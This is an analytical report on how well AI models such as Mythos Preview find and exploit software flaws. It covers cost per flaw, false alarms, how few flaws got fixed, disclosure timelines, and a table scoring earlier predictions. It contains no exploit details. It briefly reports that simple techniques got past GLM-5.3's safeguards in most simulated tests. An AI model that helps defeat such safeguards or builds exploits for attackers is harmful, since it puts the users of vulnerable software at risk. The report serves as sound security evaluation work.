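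The total number of flaws found can't show on its own which of two models is better, because it also depends on how much was spent on the search. Suppose a company spends $10,000 on an older model in March and finds 10 serious flaws, then spends $100,000 on a newer model in April and finds 50. It has found five times as many flaws, but each has cost $2,000 instead of $1,000. The higher cost per flaw doesn't show that the newer model is worse, because a search usually finds the easiest flaws first and the rest take more effort.

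The browser maker Mozilla reported one of the clearest gains. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of them high-severity. Anthropic reported in May that Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in a later version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview.

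Wiblin's monthly figures suggest that Mythos Preview wasn't the only cause of the increase. Firefox had 25 security fixes in January, about 65 a month in February and March, when Mozilla was using Opus 4.6 with a new harness, and 423 in April. Of April's fixes, 271 were linked to Mythos Preview. The other 152 were still more than twice the total for February or March.

Other companies reported large gains, though they often used several models. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks found 75 bugs with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, compared with its usual 5 to 10 a month. About 30 per cent of the models' findings across its products were false alarms, but the rate fell as the company gave the models more information about the systems they were searching. Cloudflare, which runs infrastructure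 for many websites, told Anthropic that it had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high-severity or critical, and that its team considered the false-alarm rate better than that of human testers.

### The evidence from AISLE and curl

There is good evidence that earlier models could already find many flaws. Before Mythos Preview, Ben Asher and colleagues reported that Claude had found more than 500 zero-days in well-tested open-source software. According to Epoch AI, the security start-up AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview.

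Recognising a flaw in 20 suspicious lines of code is far easier than finding those lines among millions. AISLE's result shows that part of the skill was already widespread, but it doesn't show that a small model would have found the same flaws at a similar cost. Anyone who can afford to run a cheap model on every part of a program might still make up for some of the model's weaknesses.

Mythos Preview reported five flaws in curl, a widely used program for transferring data. After hours of checking, the maintainers confirmed one as a low-severity vulnerability. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) classes three of the other four as false alarms and one as a bug with no security impact. Epoch AI counts all four as false alarms. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found more advanced problems than earlier tools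 had.

Curl is among the most heavily checked programs in the world, and its maintainers had already scanned it with several AI tools. The result could mean that the model is weak, or that it is strong but curl had few flaws left to find. It is a poor guide to how the model would perform on software that nobody had examined for years.

Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly better than earlier models at building exploits, but that its advantage in finding flaws on a fixed budget was uncertain. In the most direct comparison of exploit building, according to Wiblin, Opus 4.6 produced two fully working exploits for one version of Firefox, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Epoch AI thought that, when searching for flaws, Mythos Preview improved mainly by raising fewer false alarms and better judging how important each flaw was. Those improvements could still matter a great deal,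 because experts' time was the scarce resource.

A fair test would remove the difference in spending by giving both models the same budget, along with the same tools and the same copy of each program. Researchers would run each search several times, on code newer than both models' training data so that neither could have been trained on a published flaw. Experts who didn't know which model had written each report would count the distinct, serious flaws and record how long they spent rejecting false alarms. Researchers should repeat the test with several budgets, since one model might do better on a small budget and the other on a large one.

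Companies already have much of the data for a rougher check. They could rerun the older model with April's full budget on the code from before any of April's fixes. Another option is to compare organisations that had access to Mythos Preview with similar ones that didn't. Outsiders can't easily make this comparison because Anthropic didn't name the 40 or so additional organisations in its announcement.

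### From finding flaws to fixing them

Anthropic searched more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and tracks the results on a public dashboard. It pays security firms to check some of the findings, then reports confirmed flaws to the software's maintainers. It also sends maintainers some unchecked findings, often at their request.

At first, the public could check very little, partly because researchers normally keep a flaw secret while developers prepare a fix. Anthropic's policy allowed up to 90 days for that. In April, VulnCheck found 40 CVE entries that credited Anthropic's researchers, only one of which was explicitly linked to Project Glasswing.

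By 22 May, the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high-severity or critical. Reviewers, mostly from the outside firms, had checked 1,752 of the 6,202 and found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 of them were serious. Anthropic applied the same proportion to the rest and estimated that it had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws in open-source code. The original claim of "thousands" was therefore plausible, but reviewers had confirmed about 1,100. Glasswing's partners reported finding more than 10,000 others in their own software, which outsiders can't check.

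Maintainers rated the findings as less severe than Claude did. Garrity reports that, among findings both had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as high-severity or critical, compared with 51.3 per cent for maintainers.

In November, the dispute shifted to how few of the flaws had been fixed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported VulnCheck's finding that Anthropic's public ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed and listed another 4,866 as reported to maintainers. The flaws marked as fixed were about 0.6 per cent of the 37,966 total findings.

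VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls this "a staggering failure". But the German news site KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the same dashboard also gives a larger count of 629 flaws that maintainers had fixed. That count includes every fix Anthropic knows about, whether or not the maintainer replied to the report.

| | 22 May | September | 2 November |
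|---|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Marked "fixed" in the ledger | Not available | 202 | 217 |
| Fixed by maintainers, according to the dashboard | 97 | 421 | 629 |

VulnCheck argued that fixes had stalled, citing a rise of only 15 in the ledger's count between September and November. The dashboard's count rose by 208 over the same period. The ledger may be slower to update because Anthropic normally waits after a fix before publishing the details.

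The fix rate also depends on the denominator. Most of the 37,966 findings had never reached a maintainer, so nobody could have been expected to fix them. Anthropic had reported 5,087, and maintainers had fixed 12 per cent of those. In May the figure was 6 per cent (97 of 1,596), according to dashboard text posted to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026).

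Progress was still slow by the more generous count. Even if all 629 fixes were for flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, about six in ten of those early reports would have had no known fix more than five months later. Some of them were probably false alarms or unimportant bugs, because most of the early reports had gone to maintainers unchecked. Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, but that average could cover only the quickest cases, because maintainers had fixed only 75 of 530 by then.

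The main bottleneck is the time people have to check reports. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) said in October that people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. The service, OSS Scanner, lets maintainers request free scans and check the results themselves, which removes the delay at Anthropic but gives volunteer maintainers more work.

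Curl's maintainers then received another 45 reports. Of the 34 they had made public by early November, they rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity and had yet to assess nine. The dashboard gives a much higher "true positive" rate of 94.2 per cent, but that covers only the 6,376 findings that outside firms reviewed, and it includes bugs that somebody else had already reported and bugs that maintainers don't consider worth fixing. Both figures can be accurate, but the maintainers' is the better guide to how much useful work a report creates.

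Companies can fix flaws much faster when they own the code. Anthropic reported that businesses used its Claude Security tool to fix more than 2,100 flaws in their own software in the three weeks after its release. The tool ran Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, which meant many defenders could benefit without Mythos Preview.

By 9 November, VulnCheck had identified 442 CVE entries for flaws credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two. At the overall exploitation rate of about 1.4 per cent, they would have exploited about six. The flaws may be less useful to attackers than average, or defenders may have fixed them in time. VulnCheck has an interest in the dispute because it sells data about vulnerabilities, including which ones attackers exploit, but its list of entries is public.

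### General release and the spread of similar models

On 22 May, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of models like Mythos Preview. On 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. In October, Anthropic offered qualifying security professionals three levels of access with fewer restrictions and moved Glasswing's members into one of them.

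Other developers had also caught up. On 29 September, the Anthropic study *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concluded that similarly capable models "have now arrived". GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself, and simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. Anthropic competes with the model's Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models for cyber ability.

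Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3* on the Donweb company blog, reports that the model built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Blanco also cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who found that nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release. This absence of reported attacks is more informative than the quiet month before the Reuters article, because criminals could now download the model. But a month is a short time, and private use of the model is hard to detect.

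Anthropic (2026) acknowledged on 8 October that Glasswing hadn't yet achieved "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". Five weeks later, *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that from January 2027 the company would normally give developers 30 days instead of 90 before publishing a serious flaw, and 45 days for other flaws. Anthropic said different models were increasingly finding the same flaws, so an unpublished flaw was less likely to stay secret.

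If somebody else has a 5 per cent chance of finding a particular flaw each month, the flaw has an 86 per cent chance of staying secret for three months. If the monthly chance is 30 per cent, the flaw has a 70 per cent chance of staying secret for one month, but only a 34 per cent chance for three. A shorter deadline makes sense in the second case if developers can meet it. If they can't, attackers will learn from publication about a flaw that still has no fix.

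Anthropic also admitted that it hadn't published some serious flaws that were past the 90-day deadline in its old rule. It gave the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days.

### Scoring the predictions

The table compares the main predictions of April and May with events up to early December. It also includes Wiblin's claim about almost any computer, although that claim was about the model's ability at the time.

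| Date | Speaker | Claim | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic | Similar abilities will soon spread, perhaps to unsafe developers | Correct within six months, though "soon" had no date |
| 7 April | Anthropic | The fallout could be severe | Cannot be scored |
| 7 April | Anthropic | It will report publicly on the project within 90 days | Correct: it published an update after 45 days |
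| April | Wiblin | The model can break into almost any computer | Not shown, and withdrawn by Wiblin |
| 20 May | Practitioners quoted by Reuters | Access to such a model won't immediately make new kinds of attack possible | Cannot be scored for Mythos Preview; no known counterexample with GLM-5.3 in its first month |
| 20 May | Researcher quoted by Reuters | Checking and fixing flaws is harder than finding them | Correct |
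| 20 May | Adam, quoted by Reuters | Technical barriers to using such models will fall quickly | Probably correct, but the claim had no date or measure |
| 22 May | Anthropic | Many more fixes will arrive soon | Partly correct: 97 had become 629, out of 5,087 reports |
| 22 May | Anthropic | A general release will follow in the near future, once safeguards are much stronger | The release came on 9 June; how much stronger the safeguards were is a separate question |
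| 22 May | Anthropic | If a similar model appears without strong safeguards, exploiting flaws will soon become much cheaper and easier for almost anyone | Too early to score: GLM-5.3 met the condition, but its effect on real attacks is unclear |

Anthropic's most alarming claim, that the fallout could be severe, is the hardest to test, because a claim about what could happen is consistent with any outcome. The restricted access and the fixes may also have prevented the harm Anthropic warned about.

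The restricted release also couldn't test the practitioners' prediction that access to the model wouldn't immediately give attackers new powers, because attackers had no general access to Mythos Preview. It therefore doesn't confirm either side's prediction.

The claim about a similar model without strong safeguards is easier to test because GLM-5.3 is such a model. It can turn published fixes into exploits, so researchers can now look for a matching change in real attacks, such as a shorter delay between the publication of a fix and the first attack on the flaw it repairs. They would need to separate the model's effect from that of the surge in newly published flaws.

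The overdue flaws could provide more evidence in 2027. Anthropic plans to publish them whether or not the software's maintainers have released a fix. Researchers could then compare attacks on fixed and unfixed software, as with the PHP flaws. But publication would help attackers, so the comparison would measure the flaws' danger after publication, which may be greater than it was while they were secret.
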